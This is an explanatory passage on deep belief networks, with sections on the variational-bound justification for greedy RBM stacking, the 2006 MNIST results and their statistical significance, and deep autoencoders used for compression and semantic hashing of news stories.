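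B(*v*) = Σₕ Q(*h* | *v*) [log p(*h*) + log p(*v* | *h*)] − Σₕ Q(*h* | *v*) log Q(*h* | *v*)

Then log p(*v*) equals B(*v*) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to the true posterior. The divergence is never negative, so B(*v*) is a lower bound on log p(*v*), called the variational bound.

Suppose the second RBM starts as an upside-down copy of the first. The model is then still equivalent to the first RBM, so Q is the true posterior, the divergence is zero, and the bound equals the log-probability. In other words, the bound is tight. Steps 2 to 4 keep Q(*h* | *v*) and p(*v* | *h*) fixed, so only the term Σₕ Q(*h* | *v*) log p(*h*) can change. Averaged over the training set, this is the log-probability that the second RBM assigns to the responses it is trained on. Training therefore raises the bound, and the log-probability must stay at or above the bound:

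log p after training ≥ B after training ≥ B before training = log p before training

We can check this with the small RBM from the previous section, which has two visible units, one hidden unit and weights of 1 and −1. Suppose the training set contains only the input (1, 0). The upper layers can only change how often the hidden unit is on.

| Probability that the hidden unit is on | Bound | log p(1, 0) | p(1, 0) |
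|---|---|---|---|
| 0.560 (first RBM alone) | −0.893 | −0.893 | 0.409 |
| 0.731 (highest bound) | −0.831 | −0.781 | 0.458 |
| 0.9 | −0.945 | −0.681 | 0.506 |

The bound and the log-probability are equal in the first row, and both are higher in the second. Greedy training maximises the bound, so it leads to the second row, even though the third has a higher log-probability and would model the data better. Once the two differ, a higher bound does not always mean a better model.

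This matters from the third hidden layer on, because the bound is generally no longer tight when that layer is added. Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, point out that the log-probability can then fall even if the new RBM starts as an upside-down copy of the one below. It cannot fall below the log-probability of the first RBM alone, because the bound started at that value and has only risen. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) describes the guarantee for deeper layers as being that each new layer either improves the generative model or makes its inference more accurate, and it is usually hard to tell which.

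*Representational Power of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Deep Belief Networks* (Le Roux and Bengio, 2008) proved a limit on what a second layer can gain through the bound. Even if the second RBM models the first layer's responses perfectly, the network only generates images with the same distribution as the first RBM's one-step reconstructions of the training data. In the small example, the 0.458 in the second row is the probability that (1, 0) is reconstructed as itself. The quality of the first layer therefore limits what greedy training of the second can achieve, but greedy training fits the first layer without taking later layers into account.

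Le Roux and Bengio tried training the first layer to make its reconstructions match the data's distribution instead. On a toy problem with ten-bit patterns, the resulting two-layer network fitted both training and test data clearly better than one trained with contrastive divergence throughout. The criterion compares every training example with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the training set's size. Arnold and Ollivier (2012), in *Layer-wise training of deep generative models*, proposed training each layer on the optimistic assumption that the layers above will do as well as possible. Their theorem limits how far the finished model can fall short of the best possible one, whereas the original proof only compares it with the model before the layer was added. But their theorem assumes that the bottom layer is trained perfectly, which is also unrealistic.

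### Conditions that practice did not meet

The guarantee depends on each RBM learning by maximum likelihood, or at least by a method that reliably raises the log-probability of its training data. Hinton and colleagues used contrastive divergence and acknowledged that this "voids the guarantee", because an update can lower that log-probability. They still found it reassuring that extra layers would improve an imperfect model if each layer was trained patiently enough.

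Each new RBM must also start as an upside-down copy of the one below, or from another starting point that makes the bound tight. Salakhutdinov and Murray report that they usually skipped this in practice. The copy also constrains the layer sizes. Turning over an RBM with 784 visible and 500 hidden units gives one with 500 visible and 784 hidden units, so the second hidden layer needs at least 784 units, and any extra ones can start with zero weights. Hinton and colleagues avoided the issue in the proof by giving all layers the same size, but the digit network in the same paper had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, so its second hidden layer was too small to hold the copy. According to the lecture slides, the proof "only applies to unreal cases".

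The proof did not cover the networks people trained in practice, so researchers had to measure the benefit of extra layers. Salakhutdinov and Murray estimated the intractable constant Z by annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from a simple model with a known constant to the trained one. They trained three RBMs with 500 hidden units on black-and-white versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, then added a second layer of 2,000 units to each. The table gives the average log-probability of a test image in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The figures for two layers are estimates of the lower bound, with a total error of about 2 nats.

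| Contrastive divergence steps | One layer | Two layers, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −125.5 | −100.6 |
| 3 | −105.5 | −98.3 |
| gradually raised from 1 to 25 | −86.3 | −86.2 |

Adding a second layer helped most when the first was poorly trained, and made no measurable difference to the best-trained one. Even when the second RBM started as an upside-down copy of the first, the estimate only reached −86.0, a change within the margin of error. Training the single RBM more carefully gained 39 nats, more than adding a second layer to the poorly trained one did.

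Theis, Gerwinn and colleagues (2010), in *In All Likelihood, Deep Belief Is Not Enough*, found much the same with 4 × 4 patches of natural photographs. When they trained each layer more thoroughly, two extra layers improved the fit by only about 0.1 bit per component of a patch. A mixture of two Gaussians modelled the patches better than their three-layer network. When the added layers were ordinary RBMs, which have no connections between visible units, the model was worse than the first layer alone. They also estimated the limit that Le Roux and Bengio had derived, and concluded that even an ideal second layer would probably not have helped much.

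These results weaken the case for stacking RBMs to model the distribution of images, but they don't directly show whether stacking helps a classifier. The proof doesn't show this either. It concerns the log-probability of the training inputs and involves no labels, so it does not guarantee lower classification error or weights that are easier to fine-tune. If the label were the parity of the pixels, for instance, even a perfect model of the images might not help predict it. According to the lecture slides, which use this example, pretraining makes sense when the image and its label come from the same underlying causes, because then it is worth recovering the causes from the image first. That is an assumption about the data, and it needs evidence from actual tasks.

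### Up-down fine-tuning

Greedy training never revises the lower layers in the light of the upper ones. Hinton and colleagues therefore followed it with a fine-tuning stage, the up-down algorithm, which trains all the layers together to generate better images. It first separates the upward weights, used for inference, from the downward weights, used for generation. Until then they were the same. Each update has three parts:

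1. In the up-pass, an image sets the states of the hidden layers one after another through the upward weights. The downward weights then change so that each layer better reconstructs the layer below.
2. The top RBM runs a few steps of Gibbs sampling from the resulting state, and its weights change by contrastive divergence.
3. In the down-pass, the state of the top RBM generates states for the lower layers and finally an image. The upward weights then change so that they better recover each layer's states from the layer below.

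The algorithm adapts wake-sleep, a 1995 method from Hinton and others. In wake-sleep, the down-pass starts from a sample of the model's own distribution, unconnected to any training image. For the jumping house, it would generate earthquakes and trucks equally often, so the upward weights would learn to give each a probability of one half. Since inference treats the two as independent, it would then infer both causes a quarter of the time. Hinton and colleagues call this mode averaging. Starting the down-pass close to a state inferred from a real image reduces the problem, because the upward weights can learn to infer one good explanation without averaging it with the others. Starting there also avoids waiting for the top RBM to reach equilibrium.

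In the digit network, the up-down stage ran for 300 passes through the data, with 3, then 6, then 10 steps of Gibbs sampling in the top RBM. Validation error dropped noticeably each time the number of steps increased. Together with further training on the full dataset, this stage roughly halved the test error left by greedy training. But it brought the total training time to about a week, whereas the greedy stage took only a few hours per layer. Hinton and colleagues wondered whether it might be better to skip the up-down stage and use the time to train larger networks or train on more data.

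They revised the lower layers because they expected unsupervised greedy learning to underfit, missing regularities in the training data. In supervised methods such as boosting, they saw overfitting as the greater danger. A label that picks one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits of information, so 60,000 labels supply at most about 200,000 bits, while the digit network had about 1.7 million weights. When labels provide so little information to constrain the weights, refitting earlier models can do more harm than good. A generative model has to account for every pixel, so each image constrains the weights far more than its label does, and unlabelled images are often plentiful.

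Salakhutdinov and Murray's measurements somewhat support this. Their single-layer models assigned training images a log-probability about 3 nats higher than they assigned test images. With a second layer, which added about a million weights, the difference was still only about 4 nats.

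## Digit classification: the MNIST results of 2006

The first evidence that stacked RBMs could help a classifier came from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Half of the digits came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, whose writing is harder to read. Researchers could compare a new method with the many that already had published results on MNIST.

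Hinton and colleagues chose the permutation-invariant version of the task, in which a method may not use the spatial arrangement of the pixels. Such a method would do equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same random way. This rules out convolutional networks, and also enlarging the training set with slightly shifted or distorted copies. The Toronto results were records only for this version of the task, and methods that used the arrangement were well ahead. A convolutional network had reached a test error of 0.95% in 1998, and *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) reported 0.4% for one also trained on elastically distorted digits.

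### The deep belief network

The network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units, and about 1.66 million weights (784 × 500 + 500 × 500 + 500 × 2,000, plus 10 × 2,000 for the labels). The labels entered only at the top, in the third RBM, whose 510 visible units were the 500 units of the second hidden layer and ten label units, exactly one of which is on. This RBM learned which features go with which digit in the same way as it learned which features go together. The lower two layers were therefore pretrained without labels, while the top one used them from the start, and no stage used backpropagation.

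Each layer trained for 30 passes through 44,000 images, in batches of 100 with ten examples of each digit. To classify a test image, the procedure computes the features in the second hidden layer and then tries each label in turn. Let *aⱼ* be the input that top unit *j* receives from the features, including its bias, *uⱼₖ* its weight to label *k*, and *dₖ* the bias of that label. Then

p(label *k* | features) ∝ exp(*dₖ*) · Πⱼ (1 + exp(*aⱼ* + *uⱼₖ*))

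This sums over all 2²⁰⁰⁰ states of the top layer, which is possible because the sum can be written as a product with one factor per unit. Most of the computation is in finding the *aⱼ*, which are the same for all ten labels.

The error rate depended a good deal on how the network's answer was read out. Letting the label units settle through a few steps of Gibbs sampling raised it by almost 1 percentage point. Using the formula but switching the lower units on and off at random raised it by about half a point, and replacing those random states with probabilities removed this increase. Both increases are larger than the network's lead over its closest rivals.

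| Stage | Training images | Test error | Mistakes in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy training | 44,000 | 2.49% | 249 |
| Up-down fine-tuning | 44,000 | 1.39% | 139 |
| Further training on the full set | 60,000 | 1.25% | 125 |

Hinton and colleagues chose the learning rate and similar settings using 10,000 validation images separate from the 44,000 training images. The last stage of training took 59 more passes and stopped when the error on the full training set had fallen to the level reached earlier on the 44,000 images. They therefore did not use the test images to decide when to stop.

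### The rivals

| Permutation-invariant method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network, 500–500–2,000 hidden units | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine, degree-9 polynomial kernel | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, 500–300 hidden units | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, 800 hidden units | 1.53% |
| Nearest neighbour, best version | 2.8% |
| Backpropagation, 500–150 hidden units, squared error | 2.95% |

Burges and Schölkopf had reported the support vector machine's score of 1.4% ten years earlier, in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*. They tested on 10,000 MNIST images and used a kernel of degree 5, which multiplies two images pixel by pixel, adds up the products and raises the total to the fifth power. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves that total unchanged.

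Ordinary backpropagation had improved much more in the meantime. The 2.95% network used squared error, while the two networks near 1.5% used cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. One of them also had a carefully chosen penalty on large weights, and the other used small starting weights, very small weight updates and early stopping. Simard and colleagues suggested that faster computers had also helped by making hundreds of passes through the data practical. Together, these changes reduced the error rate by about 1.4 percentage points, roughly five times the deep belief network's lead over the improved networks.

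Sources differ slightly on the two backpropagation figures. John Platt supplied the 1.53% privately, but his own paper with Simard and Steinkraus gives 1.6% for a network of the same size, trained on 50,000 images with the other 10,000 kept for validation. The network with 500 and 300 units was apparently Hinton's own. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, by LeCun and Cortes, lists a network of that description as unpublished work by Hinton from 2005, with an error of 1.53% instead of 1.51%. These differences don't change the ranking. But if the published 800-unit network was trained on only 50,000 images, the fairest comparison is with the deep belief network trained on 44,000, which had an error of 1.39% and so leads by about 0.2 points.

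### Pretraining without labels, then backpropagation

The second route, which Hinton and Salakhutdinov described in *Science* that July, is closer to what most people later meant by pretraining. They trained a stack of the same size, 784–500–500–2,000, for 100 passes over all 60,000 images without labels. Then they added ten softmax output units and fine-tuned the whole network by gradient descent on the cross-entropy.

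They kept the learning rate very low in the pretrained layers to avoid changing the weights too much. They used a rate five times higher for the output layer, which had not been pretrained. To decide when to stop, they first ran the whole procedure on 50,000 images and noted the training cross-entropy at which the network made the fewest mistakes on the other 10,000. In the final run, the network reached that value after 77 passes and had a test error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for backpropagation from random initialisation and 1.4% for a support vector machine.

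In *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images* (October 2006), Hinton reported three more networks of this kind, each pretrained on a different set of 50,000 images. After fine-tuning, which ended with all 60,000 images, their error rates were 1.13%, 1.06% and 1.18%. Hinton reached a lower error rate, 0.97%, with a hybrid method. He started from the deep belief network after its up-down stage and continued training with a weighted average of the backpropagation and generative gradients, using validation images to choose the weighting.

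The pretrained networks' advantage over support vector machines disappeared once both methods could use the geometry of the images. With extra copies of each training image shifted by up to two pixels, the pretrained networks' average error fell from 1.12% to 0.65%, but the support vector machine's fell from 1.4% to 0.56%. The support vector machine's images had also been straightened beforehand. Hinton suggested that pretraining had already captured some of the geometry, leaving less for the shifted copies to add.

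### How large the lead was

If we treat the 10,000 test images as a random sample, the standard error of an error rate *p* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.0125 × 0.9875 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0011

or 0.11 percentage points for the deep belief network. The support vector machine's standard error is about 0.12. Had the two faced separate samples, the difference between them would have a standard error of 0.16 points, slightly more than the actual difference of 0.15.

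That is too harsh, because both methods classified the same images, and only those that exactly one method got wrong affect the comparison. If the methods share *s* mistakes, there are 125 + 140 − 2*s* such images. If they are also equally good, the difference in mistakes has a standard deviation of about √(265 − 2*s*). With 80 shared mistakes this is about 10, so a lead of 15 is only 1.5 standard deviations. The lead would reach two standard deviations only if about 105 of the network's 125 mistakes were shared. Hinton and colleagues printed all 125 misread digits but did not report the overlap.

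The pretrained network's lead over backpropagation is less likely to be due to chance. The backpropagation network with 1.51% error made 26 more mistakes, a difference of at least two standard errors if the two networks shared 54 or more mistakes. An overlap that large seems likely, since every method tends to misclassify badly written digits. The 1.2% and 1.6% error rates in *Science* differ by about 40 mistakes, or 2.4 standard errors even if the networks had no mistakes in common.

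Test error also varies during training. Hinton and colleagues kept training the finished network for six weeks at a very small learning rate, and its test error fluctuated between 1.12% and 1.31%. It was 1.18% on the pass with the fewest training mistakes. At 1.31%, the network's lead over the support vector machine is only nine images. Hinton's three later networks are stronger evidence of a lead, since all of them beat 1.4% by at least 22 images, but they were tested on the same images, so their results don't average out the peculiarities of that test set.

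The standard error also assumes that the images are independent, which is not quite true. LeCun and Cortes estimate that about 250 people wrote the training digits, and none of them wrote any of the test digits. If one person in the test set writes sevens oddly, many of that person's sevens may be misclassified, so the uncertainty about the error rate on a new group of writers is larger than 0.11 points. The original test set had 60,000 images, which would have reduced the standard error to about 0.05 points, but the public version contains only 10,000. *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructed the missing 50,000 and rechecked nearest-neighbour methods, support vector machines and several kinds of neural network, but not deep belief networks.

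Sampling error makes a difference of a few tenths of a point weak evidence either way, but a larger flaw is that the comparison changed depth, size and pretraining all at once. The backpropagation networks had either one hidden layer and about 635,000 weights or two hidden layers and about 545,000, while the pretrained networks had three hidden layers and 1.66 million weights. Neither of the two 2006 papers trained the same deep classifier from random initialisation. Hinton's October report did, and the error roughly doubled without pretraining. On their own, the two papers establish that a pretrained deep network could match or beat the best permutation-invariant methods, but not that pretraining was the reason.

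### Few bits in a label, many in an image

The Toronto group explained the results mainly in terms of generalisation. Hinton and Salakhutdinov argued that after pretraining, most of the information in the weights comes from modelling the images, and the labels only adjust them slightly. Hinton and colleagues used the same contrast to justify revising the lower layers, noting that an image contains many bits and a label only a few.

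Specifying one of ten equally likely labels takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A crude upper limit for an image is one bit per black-or-white pixel. A more realistic figure is the 86 nats, or 124 bits, per test image that Salakhutdinov and Murray measured for their best single-layer model.

| Source of information | Bits per example | Bits from 60,000 examples | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3.32 | 199,000 | 0.12 |
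| Image, using the measured model | 124 | 7.5 million | 4.5 |
| Image, one bit per pixel | 784 | 47 million | 28 |

The first row shows that labels alone cannot determine the weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the network would have about 2^1,660,000 possible settings, but there are only about 2^199,000 ways to label 60,000 images, so on average an enormous number of settings must produce the same labelling. Pretraining uses the images to make much of the choice among those settings. Hinton, Revow and Dayan had used the same reasoning in 1994 to explain how 7,000 images could be enough to fit 384,000 parameters in a set of autoencoders.

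Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Hinton reported that after up-down fine-tuning, the deep belief network did about as well on test images as on training images. Simard and colleagues' 800-unit network had no pretraining, and its error fell from 1.6% to 0.7% when it also trained on elastically distorted digits. A shortage of information about digits had apparently limited its accuracy, though the distortions also supplied knowledge of geometry.

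But weights that the labels leave undetermined can still be good. The same 800-unit network had about three weights for every bit of label information and still classified more than 98% of test digits correctly. Small starting weights and early stopping also make some solutions more likely than others, and the count of bits doesn't include their effect. Avoiding overfitting doesn't guarantee the best classifier either. The networks that Hinton fine-tuned by backpropagation fitted their training labels almost perfectly, yet made fewer test errors than the deep belief network. And many of the bits that a model learns from an image can describe the thickness and slant of the strokes, which do little to identify the digit.

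The argument is also not a reason to train one layer at a time. It supports any method of learning from the images, including methods that learn from the labels at the same time, as Hinton's 0.97% hybrid did in its last stage. In 2015, *Lateral Connections in Denoising Autoencoders Support Supervised Learning* significantly improved the permutation-invariant record by training a deep network to classify digits and restore corrupted inputs simultaneously, without layer-wise pretraining.

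The bit-counting argument does not exclude the optimisation explanation either. Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote that pretraining "reduces overfitting and makes learning faster", and in his October report Hinton blamed backpropagation's difficulties on both the small amount of information in labels and the choice of starting weights. Small weights lead to vanishing gradients, and large ones may trap the network near a poor local optimum. Counting bits addresses only the labels problem, and one would expect a low test error from solving either problem.

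If the shortage of label information was the main problem, however, pretraining should matter less as labels accumulate. Each label supplies 3.32 bits, so it would take about 500,000 labelled digits to supply one bit per weight in the Toronto network. *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*, a later set of slides by Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, calls this shortage the "label poverty problem" and suggests either learning features from unlabelled data by building a generative model of the images or working very hard to get lots of labels.

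## Deep autoencoders and document retrieval

The main subject of Hinton and Salakhutdinov's *Science* paper, which gave digit classification only one paragraph, was the deep autoencoder, a network with several hidden layers on either side of a narrow code. Since the 1980s, researchers had expected deep autoencoders to compress data well, but had struggled to train them with backpropagation. Autoencoders also offer a cleaner test than classifiers of why pretraining helps. An autoencoder's target is its own input, so pretraining and fine-tuning learn from the same data, and a shortage of label information cannot affect the result.

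### Unrolling the stack

The first half of a deep autoencoder, the encoder, turns the input into a short list of numbers called the code. The second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an approximation of the input. A stack of RBMs supplies starting weights for both halves, because each RBM's weights work in both directions. For digits, Hinton and Salakhutdinov trained four RBMs with layers of 784, 1,000, 500, 250 and 30 units. They then "unrolled" the stack by using its weights once on the way up and again, in reverse order, on the way down. Leaving out the biases, the network computes

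code = *W*₄ σ(*W*₃ σ(*W*₂ σ(*W*₁ *v*)))

reconstruction = σ(*W*₁ᵀ σ(*W*₂ᵀ σ(*W*₃ᵀ σ(*W*₄ᵀ · code))))

where *v* is the image and ᵀ marks a weight matrix used in the downward direction. The code units are linear, so a code can contain any real numbers. The hidden units now pass on their probabilities instead of random states, which makes the whole network an ordinary feedforward one that backpropagation can train.

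Fine-tuning treats the two copies of each matrix as separate weights and adjusts all eight matrices together. For images with intensities between 0 and 1, it minimises the cross-entropy

−Σᵢ [*pᵢ* log *p̂ᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *p̂ᵢ*)]

where *pᵢ* is the intensity of pixel *i* and *p̂ᵢ* is its reconstruction. Hinton and Salakhutdinov used the method of conjugate gradients, which chooses a series of directions and searches along each one for a low point, on batches of 1,000 images.

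The proof that extra layers improve a deep belief network requires each layer to be at least as large as the one below it. Deep autoencoders have a narrow middle layer, so the proof does not apply to them, as Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2011) point out in *Discovering Binary Codes for Documents by Learning Deep Generative Models*. The case for pretraining autoencoders therefore rests on experiments.

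### A deep network that learned only the average

The most informative experiment used artificial images whose number of underlying factors was known. Each 28 × 28-pixel image showed a smooth curve through three randomly chosen points. The points' six coordinates are enough to specify the image, but their relation to the pixels is highly nonlinear. The encoder had layers of 784, 400, 200, 100, 50, 25 and 6 units, and the decoder mirrored it, giving the network eleven hidden layers. Hinton and Salakhutdinov trained it on 20,000 images and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

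With pretraining, the network reconstructed the test curves almost perfectly, with an average squared error of 1.44 per image. Principal components analysis (PCA), which describes each example by its position along the few directions in which the data vary most, had an error of 5.90 with 18 components. Logistic PCA, a version whose outputs pass through the logistic function, had an error of 7.64 with six components and 2.45 with 18. Logistic PCA is in effect an autoencoder with no hidden layers except the code, so comparing it with the deep network shows what the other layers contribute.

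Without pretraining, the same deep network produced the average of the training images for every input curve, even after prolonged fine-tuning. The average is the best possible output for a network that ignores its input, and a network can produce it by learning only the biases of its output units, which receive the error directly. To reach the first hidden layer, the error signal must pass back through ten layers of logistic units, enough for the gradient to vanish. Hinton and Salakhutdinov attributed the failure of small starting weights to such tiny gradients.

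They plotted the error on test images, but a network that gives the same output for every input cannot be fitting its training images either. Random initialisation therefore led to a failure to fit, and pretraining removed it, as the optimisation explanation predicts. Overfitting can't explain the failure, since the network never learned enough about individual training images to overfit them.

The experiment also included a shallow autoencoder with a 784–532–6 encoder, which learned with or without pretraining. Its encoder and the deep one each have about 420,000 weights, so the deep network failed because of its depth, not its number of weights. Pretraining still made fine-tuning of the shallow network much faster, and Hinton and Salakhutdinov report in the paper's supplement that pretraining took less time than ten iterations of fine-tuning.

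Depth itself brought only a modest gain on this task. When both networks were pretrained, a 784–100–50–25–6 encoder did slightly better than a 784–108–6 one with about the same number of weights, roughly 85,000. The advantage disappeared as the networks grew. A large shallow autoencoder without pretraining would apparently have done almost as well.

The curves result is strong evidence about one way of training from random initialisation, but it does not show that deep autoencoders need pretraining. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, trained the same network from random weights with a more powerful optimiser. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, did the same with better-chosen starting weights and a modified form of gradient descent.

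In the same paper, Hinton and Salakhutdinov instead attributed the benefit of pretraining their digit classifier to better generalisation. The two accounts are compatible because the tasks differ. The classifier had three wide hidden layers and labels that carried little information, whereas the curves autoencoder had eleven hidden layers, a very narrow code and a target of 784 pixel values for every example. Pretraining may have solved an optimisation problem in the autoencoder and a generalisation problem in the classifier, so the curves result is no reason to prefer the optimisation explanation for classifiers.

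The finding that the exact pretrained weights did not matter, as long as pretraining reached a good region, is more specific for the deep autoencoder, where a good region has to be one from which fine-tuning can make progress at all. In *Semantic hashing*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2009) also observed that the exact pretrained weights did not matter for networks trained on documents. Their results also changed little when they varied the number of layers or units per layer.

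### Digits and faces

Hinton and Salakhutdinov next compressed each real image to 30 numbers. The table gives the average squared errors, which are comparable only within a row because they depend on the scale of the pixels.

| Images | Numbers in the code | Deep autoencoder | Logistic PCA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves | 6 | 1.44 | 7.64 | not reported |
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 3.00 | 8.01 | 13.87 |
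| Face patches | 30 | 126 | not reported | 135 |

The digit network's error was more than 60% lower than that of logistic PCA. The exact architecture mattered little, since cutting the first hidden layer from 1,000 units to 500 barely changed performance. A version that compressed each image to two numbers separated the ten digits better in a two-dimensional plot than the first two principal components did, even though it was trained without labels.

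The gain on faces was only about 7%. Hinton and Salakhutdinov made 165,600 patches of 25 × 25 pixels by rotating, rescaling and cropping 400 photographs of 40 people, and kept the patches of ten people for testing. The network's hidden layers before the code had 2,000, 1,000 and 500 units. They argued that squared error understates the improvement because it gives too little weight to the fine detail that people notice in a face. This was also the only dataset on which they saw overfitting, and it was slight. But when Martens repeated the pretraining on faces, every network had a very high error on new faces even before fine-tuning, so the face result is the least secure of the three.

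The supplement compares pretraining with random initialisation only on the curves. For digits and faces, the comparison with PCA shows that a fine-tuned deep autoencoder can compress images much better than a linear method, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from pretraining and how much from depth.

### Finding similar news stories

A short code that preserves the content of a document should also help find similar documents. Hinton and Salakhutdinov tested this on 804,414 Reuters newswire stories, which people had sorted into 103 topics. They called the collection Reuters Corpus Volume II, but its size matches that of Volume I, which Lewis, Yang and colleagues describe in *RCV1* (2004). They split the stories at random into equal halves for training and testing. The network took the same input as the RBM for documents, a list of 2,000 word-stem proportions that ignores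 word order and leaves out very common words such as "the".

The encoder had layers of 2,000, 500, 250, 125 and 10 units, so it reduced each story to ten numbers. Fine-tuning used a softmax output layer over the 2,000 stems and minimised the cross-entropy −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *p̂ᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the proportion of stem *i* in the story. Neither pretraining nor fine-tuning used the topic labels, and the network did not overfit.

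To test the codes, they took one test story as the query and ranked all the others by the cosine of the angle between their codes and the query's:

cos(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *xₖyₖ* / (|*x*| |*y*|)

The cosine is 1 when two codes point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The score was the fraction of retrieved stories in the same topic class as the query, averaged over all 402,207 test stories, with each used as the query in turn. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues estimate in *Deep autoencoders for document retrieval and visualization* that this took 0.16 trillion comparisons.

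Hinton and Salakhutdinov mainly compared the autoencoder with latent semantic analysis (LSA), a well-known retrieval method based on PCA. LSA finds the code from which a linear function can best reconstruct the word counts. Before applying LSA, they replaced each count *c* with log(1 + *c*), a standard step that reduces the influence of very frequent words and slightly improved LSA's results. The autoencoder still clearly outperformed LSA. They published the comparison as curves, without numerical values for particular points.

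A shared topic label is only a rough sign that a reader looking for one story would want the other. Salakhutdinov and Hinton conceded this in their later work, but noted that they used the same measure for every method.

The autoencoder beat a linear method, and the supplement also compares it with a newer nonlinear one, locally linear embedding (LLE). LLE describes each example as a weighted mixture of its nearest neighbours, then looks for short codes that preserve those mixtures. Fitting it takes time proportional to the square of the number of examples, so Hinton and Salakhutdinov used a smaller collection, 20 Newsgroups, with 11,314 training and 7,531 test postings from 20 online discussion groups. The test postings came from a later period than the training postings, which makes this a somewhat harder test of generalisation than the random split of the Reuters stories.

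With two-number codes, LLE did better than LSA but worse than the autoencoder. With ten numbers, it did about as well as LSA and much worse than the autoencoder. Hinton and Salakhutdinov tried several neighbourhood sizes for LLE and always reported the best result, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. But they acknowledged that LLE is awkward for retrieval, because it has to find each new query's neighbours using the original word counts before computing a code.

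### Codes as memory addresses

Comparing a query with every document takes longer as the collection grows, even when the codes are short. Salakhutdinov and Hinton avoided most of this work by making the codes binary, so that each code could also serve as a memory address. They called the method semantic hashing. The system stores a pointer to each document at the address given by its code. To find similar documents, it computes the query's code and looks up the addresses that differ from that code in only a few bits.

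An ordinary autoencoder tends to use precise values between 0 and 1 in its code, and rounding these to 0 or 1 loses much of the information. Salakhutdinov and Hinton therefore added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the input of each code unit during fine-tuning. If a logistic code unit receives 1 for some documents and −1 for others, noise of this size swamps the difference, but with inputs of 12 and −12 the output stays near 1 or 0. Fine-tuning therefore pushed the inputs towards large positive or negative values, and rounding the outputs afterwards lost little information. They kept the noise for each training document fixed because changing it would have disrupted the conjugate-gradient search.

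They first tried 128-bit codes, from an encoder with layers of 2,000, 500, 500 and 128 units. These retrieved documents more accurately than LSA codes made of 128 real numbers, on both the Reuters and the newsgroup collections. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of bits in which they differ, is also very quick to compute.

However, the standard method, TF-IDF, was slightly more accurate than the 128-bit codes when retrieving only a few documents. TF-IDF compares word counts directly and gives more weight to words that are frequent in a document but rare in the collection. Its weakness is that it treats different words as unrelated. In the 2007 workshop version of *Semantic Hashing*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton gave the example of "Wolfowitz resigns" and "Gonzales quits", which have similar meanings but no words in common.

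Salakhutdinov and Hinton got the best results by combining the binary codes with TF-IDF. They used the codes to pick the 1,000 Reuters stories, or 100 newsgroup postings, closest to the query, and then ranked only those by TF-IDF. This was more accurate than ranking the whole collection by TF-IDF, so the codes must have excluded some documents that share words with the query but not its topic.

For semantic hashing itself, they used 20-bit codes, which give 2²⁰, or about a million, addresses for the 402,207 test stories. The number of addresses within four bits of a query's address is

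1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196

where the terms count the addresses that differ in zero, one, two, three and four bits. By their estimate, these addresses hold about 2,500 stories. Ranking that shortlist by TF-IDF was again at least as accurate as ranking all the stories. It was also faster and more accurate than locality-sensitive hashing, which quickly finds approximate nearest neighbours among the word counts and which they regarded as the fastest existing method.

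| Search method | Documents searched | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| LSA, 128 real numbers | 1 million | 72 ms |
| 128-bit codes | 1 million | 3.6 ms |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 402,207 | about 500 ms |
| 20-bit addresses, then TF-IDF | 402,207 | about 10.5 ms |

Producing the shortlist took only 0.5 ms of the 10.5 ms. That time depends on the length of the shortlist, not the size of the collection, although a larger collection needs longer addresses to keep the shortlist manageable. Salakhutdinov and Hinton proposed 30-bit addresses for a billion documents but did not build such a system. They also noted that two similar documents can have distant addresses, because the training objective does not prevent this. In their experiments, the system still found a good share of the relevant documents.

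According to Hinton's *Image retrieval using multilayer neural networks* (2013), Weiss, Fergus and Torralba claimed in 2008 that a fast spectral method for making binary codes, which needs no long training, retrieved images better than a deep autoencoder pretrained with RBMs. Hinton objected that they had given the autoencoder 384 ready-made features instead of the pixels, which threw away too much information at the start. Alex Krizhevsky later trained an autoencoder on the pixels, with about 67 million parameters in the encoder. Hinton's slides compare its results with the spectral method's using example images, not error rates.

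### What pretraining contributed to retrieval

The Toronto group measured how well the document codes worked before fine-tuning. A 2007 talk by Salakhutdinov and Hinton, also called *Semantic Hashing*, plotted results for ten-number codes before and after fine-tuning, alongside LSA codes of 10 and 50 numbers. In their 2011 paper, Hinton and Salakhutdinov wrote that a deep model after greedy training alone was not significantly better at retrieval than a model with one hidden layer. The extra layers improved retrieval only after backpropagation had adjusted them together.

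Hinton and Salakhutdinov thought that pretraining discovered the features and that fine-tuning only had to modify them slightly to improve the reconstructions, which is much easier for gradient descent than finding features from scratch. This is a version of the optimisation explanation. Testing it on documents would require fine-tuning the same deep network from random initialisation and comparing the resulting codes, but the retrieval experiments compared the pretrained network only with LSA, LLE, TF-IDF and locality-sensitive hashing, none of which is a deep network.

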